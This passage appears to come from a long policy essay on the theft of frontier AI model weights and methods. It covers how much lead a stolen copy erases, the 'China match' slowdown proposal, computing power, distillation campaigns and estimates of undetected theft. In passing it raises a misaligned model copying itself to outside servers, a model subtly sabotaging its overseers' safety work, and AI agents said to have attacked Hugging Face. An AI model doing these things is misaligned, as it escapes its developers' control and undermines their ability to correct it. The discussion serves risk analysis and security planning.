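Securing the weights also leaves the developer's methods unprotected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes 44 ways to obtain these methods and proposes a separate set of five security levels for them. Knowledge of the methods is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass on parts of it in a short conversation. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a huge file for months would hardly delay the theft of a page of notes. A rival could therefore narrow the lead without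 stealing the weights.

### What protection still gains

Even incomplete security keeps a model away from some attackers. SL3 should stop most criminals and terrorists, and SL4 should stop many state operations. A top state that stole the model anyway would probably guard its copy, because it wouldn't want terrorists or its enemies to have it. The world is safer if one government has a stolen model than if dozens of groups do. But if that government is the leader's closest rival, partial security does much less to preserve the lead.

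Better security can still make theft harder. Against weak defences, a state can use its ordinary hacking teams. Against SL4, it may have to use rare methods that it would lose if the victim discovered them. Aschenbrenner thought American companies only had to improve their security faster than China increased its efforts, and in 2024 he believed China was not yet trying its hardest. China is less likely to hold back as the models grow more valuable.

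Security also protects against the developer's own AI. A misaligned model might try to copy itself to outside servers, and the Task Force expects many of the defences against spies to help prevent this too. The money and time spent on security would therefore not be wasted even if no rival tried to steal the model.

The best answer to past thefts is that protection started now can still stop thieves from getting the next model. Moving to a new, isolated network may also shut out an intruder hiding in the old one, unless that intruder is an employee or came in with the hardware. A rival with an old copy would then have to improve it on its own.

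Securing the weights lets the leader plan without knowing whether a theft happened. If the leader is confident that its defences have been strong enough since a certain date, the best model a thief could have taken is the best one the leader had on that date. The leader can then assume that its rival has that model and rely only on the progress it has made since. That progress starts from zero on the day the defences become strong enough, so it helps to secure the weights well before the models can automate research.

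## The case for matching the rival's pace when models leak

Strong protection for model weights could take years to build, and until then a leader has to decide how fast to move. In the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and his co-author describe a situation in which the leader should slow down because its models are leaking, even with a rival close behind. If the rival advances mainly by copying the leader, slowing the leader also slows the rival.

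### Why slowing down could be cheap

Greenblatt and his co-author attach three conditions to this advice. Developers in the leader's country must coordinate well with one another. They must also have bad security for both methods and weights. And China's own research must be slow enough that leaked models and methods account for most of China's progress. If all three hold, the two write, slowing down early is "basically free", and it is plausible that American companies should go "however quickly China would go by default". They call this "China match".

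The aim is to have as much time as possible to prepare for the handoff to AI systems. A company that matches China's pace might never fully pause, because it would gradually use up its lead by going slower than it could. It could also match China until its models were capable enough for a handoff, and then use what was left of its lead to pause.

An invented example shows where the extra time comes from. Suppose the leader, at full speed, is six months from a dangerous model, one that can automate AI research. The rival copies each new model a month after the leader finishes it, and without copying it would move at one fifth of the leader's full speed. If the leader races, it finishes the model in month 6 and the rival copies it in month 7. A long pause then would come too late to keep the model from the rival. If the leader slows to one fifth speed, it finishes the model in month 30 and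 the rival copies it in month 31. The rival is a month behind either way, but slowing down gives the leader two more years for safety work.

The drawback of slowing down is that the leader makes less progress each month, so a rival one month behind is closer to its level. If the thefts stopped, that rival would need only one month to catch up on its own, instead of the five it would need if the leader had kept going fast. The leader therefore gives up four months of lead that it could have used if it had shut the thief out. Those months matter little while its security stays bad, because the next theft would wipe them out.

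The extra time also comes early, when AI models are weaker and do less of the safety research. Even so, by Greenblatt's formula, 24 months when AI triples the speed of AI research would yield about 46 months of safety research at the human pace. A five-month pause when AI multiplies that speed by 15 would yield about 25.

Spreading the time out may also suit the work better. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, says in 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July 2026, that developers will probably have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year in total, and a single late pause of a few months would leave little time for it.

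### A slowdown by one country

*AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July, recommends that the United States and China negotiate and verify a slowdown. Less than three weeks later, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it might have been better to have the United States regulate its own companies first and then see what China did. If China raced ahead recklessly, the United States could seek the deal then.

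Kokotajlo expected China to catch up "only a little bit" in the meantime, because so much of its progress comes from American companies. Some of what it learns is public. Everyone could see Anthropic investing heavily in coding agents, for example, and once that investment began to produce results, developers elsewhere did the same. China also gains from distillation, and from secrets that leak or that spies steal. He concluded that "the most effective way to slow down Chinese AI progress" is, ironically, for the United States to slow its own.

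This argument is broader than the roadmap's, and in one way stronger, because security can't stop a rival from noticing which American products succeed. Some of the dependence would therefore remain even if the thefts ended. But Kokotajlo did not estimate how much each channel contributes. He said he would assume that Chinese intelligence services have "deeply penetrated" all the American AI companies, though he admitted there is little transparency about it. He also called his ideas for a domestic slowdown tentative.

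His main suggestion was to limit how frontier companies use their computing power, with 80% going to serving customers and 20% to research and training. He guessed that research and training now take about half. Progress might slow by 25% or 50%, customers would pay a little less for AI, and the government could check the split without needing much capacity of its own.

A limit on the share of computing power that companies use for research would get weaker as they grew. If a company limited to 20% tripled its computing power in a year, it could use the equivalent of 60% of its old total for research, more than the 50% it used before the limit. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold companies to a rival's slower pace. Compliance would also become harder to check as AI systems took over the research, because running a model for an in-house project looks much like running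 it for a customer.

### How fast the rival is on its own

How much ground the leader loses by slowing down depends mostly on how fast the rival can move without copying. In another invented case, repeated theft has kept the rival one month behind, and the leader then pauses for six months. A rival that is *g* months behind and moves on its own at a fraction *r* of the leader's full speed catches up with a paused leader after *g* ÷ *r* months. The table gives the rival's position in months of the leader's full-speed progress.

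| Rival's own speed | When it draws level, if the thefts stop as the pause begins | Its position after six months | Its position if it also copies the leader's last model in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | Month 5 | 0.2 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| One half | Month 2 | 2 months ahead | 2.5 months ahead |
| Full speed | Month 1 | 5 months ahead | 5 months ahead |

The leader gets six months for safety work against the slowest rival and finishes about six days behind it. It finishes five months behind a rival that never needed the copies. The last column is probably more realistic for a leader with bad security, because a thief that has copied every earlier model would presumably take the latest one too and catch up in month 1, however slow its own research was.

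The table also shows why Greenblatt and his co-author suggest matching the rival's pace rather than stopping early. Even the slowest rival eventually passes a leader that stops. If the leader moved at one fifth of its full speed, that rival would never pass it.

Nobody has measured how fast China would move alone. Its shortage of computing power suggests that it would be much slower than American companies, but its developers' innovations suggest a smaller difference. If ChinaTalk's estimates mean that China would need 13 or 14 months to do by itself what American companies did in six or seven, its speed is about half of theirs. A 50% slowdown by the American companies, Kokotajlo's larger figure, would then roughly match China's pace, and a slowdown to a fifth of their current speed would let China overtake them.

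### What the leader would have to know

The leader can match its rival's pace safely only if it knows that the rival depends on leaks and how fast the rival would move without them. Hidden theft conceals both. A rival that stays eight months behind for several years must be advancing as fast as the leader, but the leader can't tell from the rival's releases how much of that speed comes from the rival's own researchers and how much from stolen weights.

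A leader that mistakes a thief for a talented competitor keeps racing, which gives the thief better models sooner. If it wrongly suspects a talented competitor of theft, it slows down and loses its lead. A leader that worries more about losing will usually prefer the first mistake, which is one reason few companies would choose to match a rival's pace on suspicion alone.

The leader could test its suspicion with a moderate slowdown. Suppose its rival's releases trail by eight months and the leader drops to half speed. For about eight months, even a rival that only follows could keep improving at the old rate, because it would still be working through what the leader had already done. After that, the rival would have to slow down only if it depended on the leader. If it turned out to be self-sufficient, the leader would have lost half of its eight-month lead, whereas it would have lost all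 of it by pausing completely for eight months. This is a reason to prefer a modest limit like Kokotajlo's to a sudden stop. A rival with a secret copy could still spoil the test by holding back releases to look dependent.

The leader can act before it has identified a specific theft. Kokotajlo's assumption about Chinese intelligence is a general presumption, and a government might reach the same view from intelligence reports without knowing which files were stolen. In practice, most evidence will be this general, because a company that knew exactly how its models were leaking could start to fix the leak.

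Greenblatt and his co-author only partly address how a leader would learn its rival's pace. Elsewhere in the roadmap, they suggest using AI systems to build verification technology and search for covert projects, which could help. But their advice on bad security takes China's default pace as given, and a company would have to estimate that pace before it could follow the advice.

### When the stolen model does research

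A stolen model that can do AI research can also speed up the rival's own work. If it tripled the rival's pace, from one fifth of the leader's original full speed to three fifths, the rival in the table would catch up in under two months instead of five, even if it stole nothing more.

The leader could respond by speeding up, since it aims to match whatever pace the rival can manage. But this quickly reduces the time gained. In the first example, the leader spent 30 months on work it could have done in six. If the rival reached three fifths of the leader's full speed at the start, matching it would stretch the same work to only 10 months.

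A rival with far fewer chips would gain less speed from the stolen model. The leader would still have to predict, before finishing a model, how much it would help a thief, because once the model is finished the thief could already have it.

The advice therefore suits the period before models can automate research, which is why the claim that a slowdown is basically free is limited to early slowdowns. That period may be short, since Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

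A rival could also speed up by spending more. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* wanted strict limits on sharing AI research, but conceded that American restrictions aimed at foreign powers would encourage those powers to invest more in their own research. A rival might react the same way when the supply of American models slows. If so, it would depend less on leaks the longer the slowdown lasted, and the leader would need to keep revising its estimate of the rival's pace.

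### Other developers at home

A rival can copy whichever leading model is easiest to steal. If three American companies slowed down and a fourth with equally bad security continued at full speed, the rival could copy the fourth's models. The three would lose customers without slowing the rival. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026, for example, would do little to slow a rival that could copy models from OpenAI or Google.

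The roadmap answers this objection by making good domestic coordination a condition of its advice, but that doesn't show the condition can be met. No single company can slow its American competitors, so the advice suits a government better than a company acting alone. A government could follow it by adopting Kokotajlo's limit on computing power, which would apply to every frontier company. The companies then wouldn't have to agree on a slowdown among themselves, which could break competition law.

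Coordination would have to cover research as well as products. If companies released fewer models but kept developing better ones internally, a rival with access to their networks could keep up by stealing the unreleased models, and the leader would have slowed only its own sales.

### Slowing down while building security

People who put security first start from the same problem but recommend something different. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories so that America's investment in AI would not be wasted. Greenblatt and his co-author conclude that, until the laboratories can be locked down, the leader has less reason to hurry if faster progress mostly helps the rival.

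Anthropic and Kokotajlo have a similar disagreement about distillation and chip smuggling, two other ways China follows American AI progress. Anthropic wants to cut them off to lengthen the American lead, while Kokotajlo thinks China's dependence on them makes an American slowdown safer.

Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly the United States could stop the leaks. If it could do so within months, the leader would soon keep any progress it made, and slowing down would mean giving up a real lead. If it would take years, racing in the meantime would mostly give the rival better models to steal. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 makes a delay of years more plausible for the most valuable weights, although Anthropic's measures against distillation and chip smuggling might work sooner.

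Kokotajlo's preferred agreement with China departs even further from Aschenbrenner's approach. It would require companies to publish their architectures and training methods, so nobody would need to steal them. In the *AI 2040* scenario, new methods are also held back and most progress comes from additional chips, partly so that less can leak to a secret project. Chips are harder to copy than ideas, but the models trained on them can still be stolen, so this arrangement would need good protection for weights.

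The two approaches work well together if the leader slows down while it builds its defences. The security-first plan of waiting to train a dangerous model looked risky because a rival that kept its pace could overtake the leader during the wait. Suppose again that the dangerous model is 12 months away at full speed and the protection needs 24 months. If all the leading American companies moved at half speed, they would be ready to build the model just as the protection was finished. A rival moving at half their full speed or less would not overtake them. A rival that could move at their full speed on its own would gain 12 months on them.

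A slowdown also makes it easier to protect the model that matters most, one that can speed up AI research. Matching the rival's pace fails once the rival has such a model, so the leader would have to finish its defences before training one. With the leaks closed, the leader could keep its later progress from the rival. It could then speed up to build a longer lead for a pause, or continue at the rival's pace with less risk of theft.

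## How much of a lead is left after a theft

Supporters of the different plans disagree first about how much a stolen model would help a rival catch up. If a copy closes most of the gap, a leader should secure its weights before pausing, or match its rival's pace until they are secure. If the lead depends on chips and experience, a theft might shorten a pause without ruining it. Either can be true, depending on the thief's computing power and methods, the age of the copy, and whether the thief can steal again.

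### A six-month lead and a four-month pause

The numbers in this example are invented. A leader believes it is six months ahead of its closest rival. It plans to pause for four months once it has a dangerous model and keep the other two months in reserve. But the rival copied the leader's model a month before the pause began, and nobody noticed. The rival needed half a month to get the copy running on its own chips. Since then, it has been improving the copy at half the leader's speed before the pause.

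To match the paused model, the rival has to reproduce the one month of progress that the leader made after the theft. This takes two months at half speed, and the rival had already worked on it for half a month when the pause began, so the leader's true lead was 1.5 months. The rival passes the leader 2.5 months before the pause ends, while the leader still thinks it has two months in reserve.

More generally, suppose the rival copies the model *a* months before the pause, needs *d* months to get it running, and then moves at a fraction *s* of the leader's earlier speed. The remaining lead, in months, is

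*d* + *a*/*s* − *a*

up to a maximum of six, the lead without any theft. In the example, this gives 0.5 + 1/0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The table varies the rival's computing power and the date of the theft. It assumes that speed is proportional to computing power, which is too simple but shows the pattern.

| Rival's computing power | Lead left if it copies the model on the day the pause begins | One month earlier | Three months earlier |
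|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the leader's | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| Half | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Equal | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |

The theft makes no difference to the lead if a rival with a fifth of the leader's computing power takes a three-month-old copy. If a rival that slow is six months from catching up, its own model must already be better than the copy. If it instead steals the model one month before the pause, the leader still has time for the four-month pause, with half a month to spare. A rival with as much computing power as the leader leaves it almost no lead, no matter when the theft happens, because the rival has kept pace since then.

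If the rival copies the paused model itself, the rival's computing power hardly affects how soon it catches up. Even a rival with the least computing power catches up in half a month, because the leader has stopped and there is nothing left to reproduce. After that, computing power determines only how quickly the rival moves ahead.

### Computing power

A thief needs chips to run the stolen model and many more to train a better one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on a country's computing power. By that measure, the United States could run about ten times as many as China.

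Even a tenth as many copies as the Americans run could amount to a large research staff. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. If each working copy of a stolen model needed the computing power of 16 H100s, the site could run about 5,000 copies at once. Training a competitive successor there would be harder. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

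China's national share of computing power would put it below the table's top row. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours' figure was 16 to one. But a pause depends on the leading project's advantage over a rival project, and neither country uses all its chips for one project. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top American companies leave a lot of the world's AI computing power to others.

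A government could narrow the gap by pooling its country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to defend the scenario AI 2027, estimated that China had 15% of the world's advanced chips and assumed that it could gather two thirds of them into one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's computing power, against 15–20% for the leading American company. America's five-to-one advantage as a country would shrink to an advantage of at most two to one for its leading company. With Epoch's newer figure of 10% for China, the same pooling would give the Chinese project about 7% of the world total, or between a third and a little under half of the leader's computing power. The middle row of the table therefore reasonably describes a determined Chinese effort, though not any Chinese company today.

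China's total computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Those would be less useful to a thief, who would have to load the stolen weights onto someone else's servers.

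The American advantage will probably grow under current export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. A change in export policy could matter more than smuggling. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

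The kind of chip also affects how long a thief needs to get the copy running. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Adapting an American model to those chips could take longer than the half month in the example. A thief with smuggled Nvidia chips would avoid most of that work.

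These national figures don't apply if the thief is an American competitor, which might have as many chips as the leader or more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. An American company that used a stolen model would risk prosecution and would have to trust its staff to keep quiet, but its chips would put it in the bottom row of the table.

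### The methods behind the weights

To train a better model than the one it copied, the rival needs training methods that the weights only partly reveal. RAND, like Aschenbrenner, puts the gain from better methods at about threefold a year. A rival with half the leader's chips and methods a year behind would therefore get about as much from its chips as the leader would from a sixth of its own. In the table, this would move the rival from the middle row to just below the top row.

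People disagree about whether a rival would be that far behind. Situational Awareness predicted that the coming breakthroughs in method would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and concluded that companies had to protect their secrets years before they needed the same protection for their weights. The AI Futures Project thinks methods spread too easily for a large gap to open. Companies study each other's models and papers, and they hire each other's researchers and question them about technical secrets. The project thinks this is why all the big developers in both countries are within about a year of one another.

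But Aschenbrenner also thought the secrets were easy to get. He wrote that a spy needed only to go to a party in San Francisco or look through an office window. If both writers are right about the leaks, a rival may already know much of what it would need to build on a stolen model, which would make the theft of the weights more damaging. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of secret separately, as *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does by giving each its own security level.

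### One theft or continuing access

A stolen copy loses value as the leader improves its models. In an early 2026 forecast update, the AI Futures Project reported that its two main forecasters thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At the faster rate, a model stolen eight months ago could handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's newest model could.

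Stealing a model also saves the thief less money the later it happens. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the value of not having to train a GPT-4-level model has been falling by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improve. At that rate, a copy that would have saved the thief $1 billion in training costs would save $500 million if stolen six months later.

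A leader can recover from a single theft if it keeps building better models and has better chips or methods than the thief. It loses this protection during a pause because it stops building better models. A stolen copy of its best model stays as good as the leader's own throughout the pause, apart from any safety improvements the leader makes.

Continuing access does more damage than a single theft. An employee working for the rival, or an undetected intruder, could copy each new version soon after the leader finished it. The rival would then stay near the left-hand column of the table, however few chips it had. A reserve of two months would not help, because the rival could take whatever the leader built with it. The rival might also learn from the leader's internal messages how long the pause would last.

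Each theft gives the leader another chance to notice, so a spy might prefer to steal only once. A spy with one good opportunity has reason to wait for the model that would help most. In a plan like Greenblatt's, that is the model the leader pauses to study.

### How much the stolen model speeds up research

A stolen model can speed up a rival's progress as well as advance its starting point. The best published evidence for the size of this speedup is still Anthropic's August estimate that its own progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

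That estimate is based on Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check all of them. The company has a reason to understate its rate of progress, since a doubling brings extra duties under its safety policy, but also a reason to overstate it, since faster progress appeals to investors. Even an honest estimate could be out of date, because Anthropic has been late to notice an acceleration before.

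The rival would gain less than the stolen model's full speedup because it already uses models of its own. If its best model speeds up its research by a factor of 1.5 and the stolen one by a factor of 2, switching makes it only a third faster. In the worked example, the rival would go from half the leader's speed to two thirds of it, and the remaining lead would fall from 1.5 months to 1 month.

Stealing a more capable model would shrink the lead more. Suppose a model good enough for a handoff tripled the speed of the weakest rival in the table, from a fifth of the leader's to three fifths. If that rival had copied the model a month before the pause, the remaining lead would fall from 4.5 months to about 1.2, too short for the four-month pause.

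A shortage of chips would limit the acceleration, because AI researchers, like human ones, need computing power to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which a developer gained a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, but no more computing power. It forecast that research would go only 25 times faster. The forecast is untested, but it suggests that a thief with few chips would get much less out of a stolen model than the leader did. Even a modest speed-up, though, can ruin a plan that depends on a lead of months.

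### Pausing at the model most worth stealing

The alignment roadmap recommends pausing late because better models do more safety research for the leader. Such models will usually do more AI research for a thief too, so the pause begins when a theft would be most valuable.

If the leader waits to pause until AI multiplies the speed of AI research by 15 instead of 3, each month of pause yields about 2.6 times as much safety research, by Greenblatt's formula. The speedup that a thief could get from the weights also grows, by a factor of up to 5. That factor would be smaller for a thief with few chips, who might therefore gain no more from the wait than the leader does.

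The pause also gives the thief more time to steal the weights, which stay on the leader's servers for months while safety researchers work with close access to them. The researchers will probably retrain the model many times, and every version is another file to protect. If news of the pause gets out, foreign intelligence services will also learn that the company has a model it considers dangerous.

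The leader could avoid this by finishing its defences before it trains such a model. It could also pause before training one, though its researchers would then have a weaker model to study. If it does neither, it is relying on nobody stealing the model during the months when a theft would do the most harm.

### Safety work that misses the stolen copy

Losing the lead would matter less if every copy of the model received the safety work. But under the roadmap, the company does much of its alignment work after the dangerous model exists. A copy stolen on the first day of the pause contains none of that work, and one stolen a month later contains at most a month of it.

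Many protections run as separate software on the leader's servers and are not part of the weights. They include filters that block dangerous requests, systems that monitor the model's behaviour and controls on who can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights could come without any of the original safeguards. It adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage a company to release its models safely.

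A flaw the leader has not yet found could be more dangerous than a missing filter. Suppose that in the third month of the pause, the leader's researchers discover that the model has been subtly sabotaging the safety work they gave it. They can retrain it and check everything it did. But in the worked example, the rival passed the leader after a month and a half. By the third month, the rival may have used its copy of the flawed model to choose training data, write code and grade answers for a successor, and repairing the copy would not repair that successor.

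The leader would not warn the rival, because the leader would not know that the rival had a copy. The rival might find the flaw by itself, since it could have excellent researchers and would have reasons to distrust a stolen model. But it would lack the original training records, which could help explain the model's behaviour, and it would expect the leader to start moving again soon. The rival is therefore more likely to use the model before studying it.

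The leader could publish what it learned, which would help anyone with a copy of the model, including a thief it did not know about. This could work well for a fix that needs little computing power and none of the original data. The leader would have to weigh the benefit against the risk of showing attackers weaknesses in a model it still ran, or giving competitors useful training methods. The case for publishing would be stronger if the leader thought an earlier theft was fairly likely.

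A rival that still has access can also steal the repaired version of the model. That makes the leader's lead even less secure, but it also gives the rival a chance to use a safer model. To do so, it would have to recognise that the new version was better, switch to it, and redo whatever it had built with the old one.

The safety work would still protect the leader from its own model and teach it lessons that apply to later models. But the pause is meant to prevent a misaligned AI from taking control anywhere, and the world is still in danger if the leader's copy is trustworthy but the stolen copy is unchanged.

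### The case that chips and know-how make the lead

Some of the best evidence on what puts a developer ahead suggests that weights are the wrong thing to worry about. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models. They fitted the equation

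ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log *c* + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is a model's score and *c* is the computing power used to train it. The term δ represents progress shared by all developers in a given period, ν the advantage of a particular developer, and ε everything else about the model.

Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared improvements in method were worth a factor of only 7.5. Proprietary methods mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others. They concluded that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing power.

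Anthropic adds that computing power also leads to better methods, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments. It expects this advantage to compound as models take over more of the research. By this reasoning, a thief with fewer chips would fall behind again even after copying today's best model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying a leader's innovations, or training on its models' output, mainly helps a rival catch up, and that the rival must make faster progress of its own to have a chance of overtaking the leader.

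*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives another reason why stolen weights might be less useful to a thief. Developers can improve a model's results by letting it do more computing each time someone uses it. If future progress came mostly from that, a thief would still have to pay the running costs, which at the scale of today's leading models would far exceed the cost of training the stolen one. A rival with few chips could then have the leader's best model but be unable to match the leader's results.

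These arguments are convincing for a race that lasts years but weaker for a pause that lasts months. If computing power produced most of a frontier model's ability, a thief who takes the weights gets that ability without buying the chips. Mertens and colleagues studied how developers build models, but a thief doesn't have to build the model it steals. Their data also end in March 2025, before models were speeding up research as much as Anthropic now reports, and count only the computing power used to train each model, not the experiments that came before. The argument about running costs is stronger, because a thief has to pay them even during a pause.

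Epoch's distinction between catching up and overtaking also assumes that the leader keeps advancing. Epoch notes that catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later. When the leader has stopped, a rival that has caught up needs only ordinary progress to overtake it.

When the pause ends, the leader can use its advantage in chips again. In the worked example, the rival moves at half the leader's old speed for the last 2.5 months of the pause, so it is 1.25 months ahead at the end. If the leader then resumed at full speed and the rival's pace did not change, the leader would be back in front after another 2.5 months. It would need less than one month to overtake a rival that had a fifth of its computing power and had copied the model on the first day. But it would never catch up with a rival with equal computing power through computing power alone.

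A company that cares only about its long-run position could accept a few months in second place, but one that paused because the next step was dangerous has more to lose. During those months, the rival could take that step with a model that nobody has finished making safe.

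## How likely it is that a frontier model has already been stolen unnoticed

A leader that plans to pause for several months needs some idea of whether a rival already has a copy of its model. Nobody has published an estimate of that probability, but forecasters and security specialists have answered closely related questions. Combining their answers with a guess at how often victims notice a theft gives a wide range of estimates. The lack of reported thefts narrows that range less than people might expect.

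### The public record

*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper from around 1 October 2026, reports that few thefts of model weights have come to light. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, had just written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every attempt they knew of by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could erase the American lead with a single click by stealing an advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and even full answers to Khanna would cover only the attempts they had noticed.

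The cases that have reached the courts involve secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure, including the design of its AI chips, for companies linked to the Chinese state. The FBI called his conviction the first in the United States for AI-related economic espionage.

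In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that the engineer, a Saudi national, was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge is unproven, but if it is true, citizens of countries other than China might also spy on AI developers.

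Each case shows that an insider may be willing to take secrets, but we can't tell from the people who were caught how many were not. War on the Rocks (2025) described indictments like the one in the Google case as reactive, because the authorities catch the spy only after the spy has gained access.

### What the distillation campaigns show

The best-documented Chinese effort to copy American models didn't require access to their weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation…*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies bought access through grey-market resellers and spread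 their requests over many accounts. Their software switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and they checked the answers for signs that the provider had tampered with them. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

Some of the dates in the advisory look wrong. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the broad pattern doesn't depend on these dates, and Just Security notes that three leading American developers had themselves disclosed large-scale extraction in February 2026.

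The distillation campaigns are good evidence that several of China's leading AI companies will break contracts and evade blocks to copy the capabilities of American models, and their government probably knows about it. This makes an attempt to steal the weights more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has succeeded or even tried. Distillation requires only a customer's access, while stealing the weights requires breaking into a guarded network or recruiting an insider. China's intelligence services have the skills to do either, but even if the government knows about the distillation, it hasn't necessarily ordered a theft.

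American politicians blur this difference by calling distillation theft. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, aimed at companies that copy models by querying them. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* likewise uses "espionage" for the extraction of capabilities described by White House adviser Michael Kratsios.

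The campaigns also suggest that developers can be slow to react to distillation, even though it leaves plenty of traces. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that hit their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The developers had this information in their own records, yet the campaigns ran for more than a year before the February disclosures. Some of the delay may have been reluctance to talk about the problem. Even so, a careful theft of weights would leave much less evidence.

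### Published estimates

The published estimates come from small groups, and most don't address whether a frontier model has already been stolen unnoticed. Dean, who wrote the security forecast for the scenario AI 2027, drew on two polls taken at workshops on AI security. Two questions on forecasting websites are also relevant. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* is a market where people bet play money, and Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* concerns the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

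| Source and date | Question | Answer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, November 2024 | Will a state "most likely" steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030? | 21 agreed, 4 were neutral, 2 disagreed | 27 workshop participants |
| Dean, January 2025 | If a state steals such weights in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | 10 workshop participants |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Will Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic disclose before 2027 that it believes a cyberattack took a proprietary model's weights? | 41% | 36 traders |
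| Metaculus, September 2026 | Will anyone confirm before 2027 that the agents took any OpenAI weights? | 7% | 14 forecasters |

The first result means that 78% of the participants agreed with a statement, not that they saw a 78% chance of theft. Someone who thought the chance was 55% and someone who thought it was 95% would both have agreed. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also likely to worry about it more than most.

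A theft that nobody noticed would count as a "no" on the Manifold question, and so would one that the company noticed and kept quiet about. Even so, the market gave a 41% chance of an announcement, which looks too high. If victims noticed and announced half of all thefts, that figure would require an 82% chance of a theft between the market's opening and the end of 2026. If they announced only a fifth, it would require a chance above 100%. Either the traders expected companies to be very good at noticing thefts and very open about them, or they weren't thinking about it carefully. A second market, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…*, stood at 50%, but it had only three traders, too few for the price to be informative.

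The Metaculus figure is about AI agents, and agents that copied weights might not have given them to a rival company. It also covers only thefts that somebody confirms.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes far stronger claims. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party, and that the United States should assume China knows every algorithmic secret the labs have. They also report that during their earlier research, between 2022 and early 2024, insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two security flaws at the company had gone unfixed for months. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable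 model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. The researcher did not know whether OpenAI had fixed them since.

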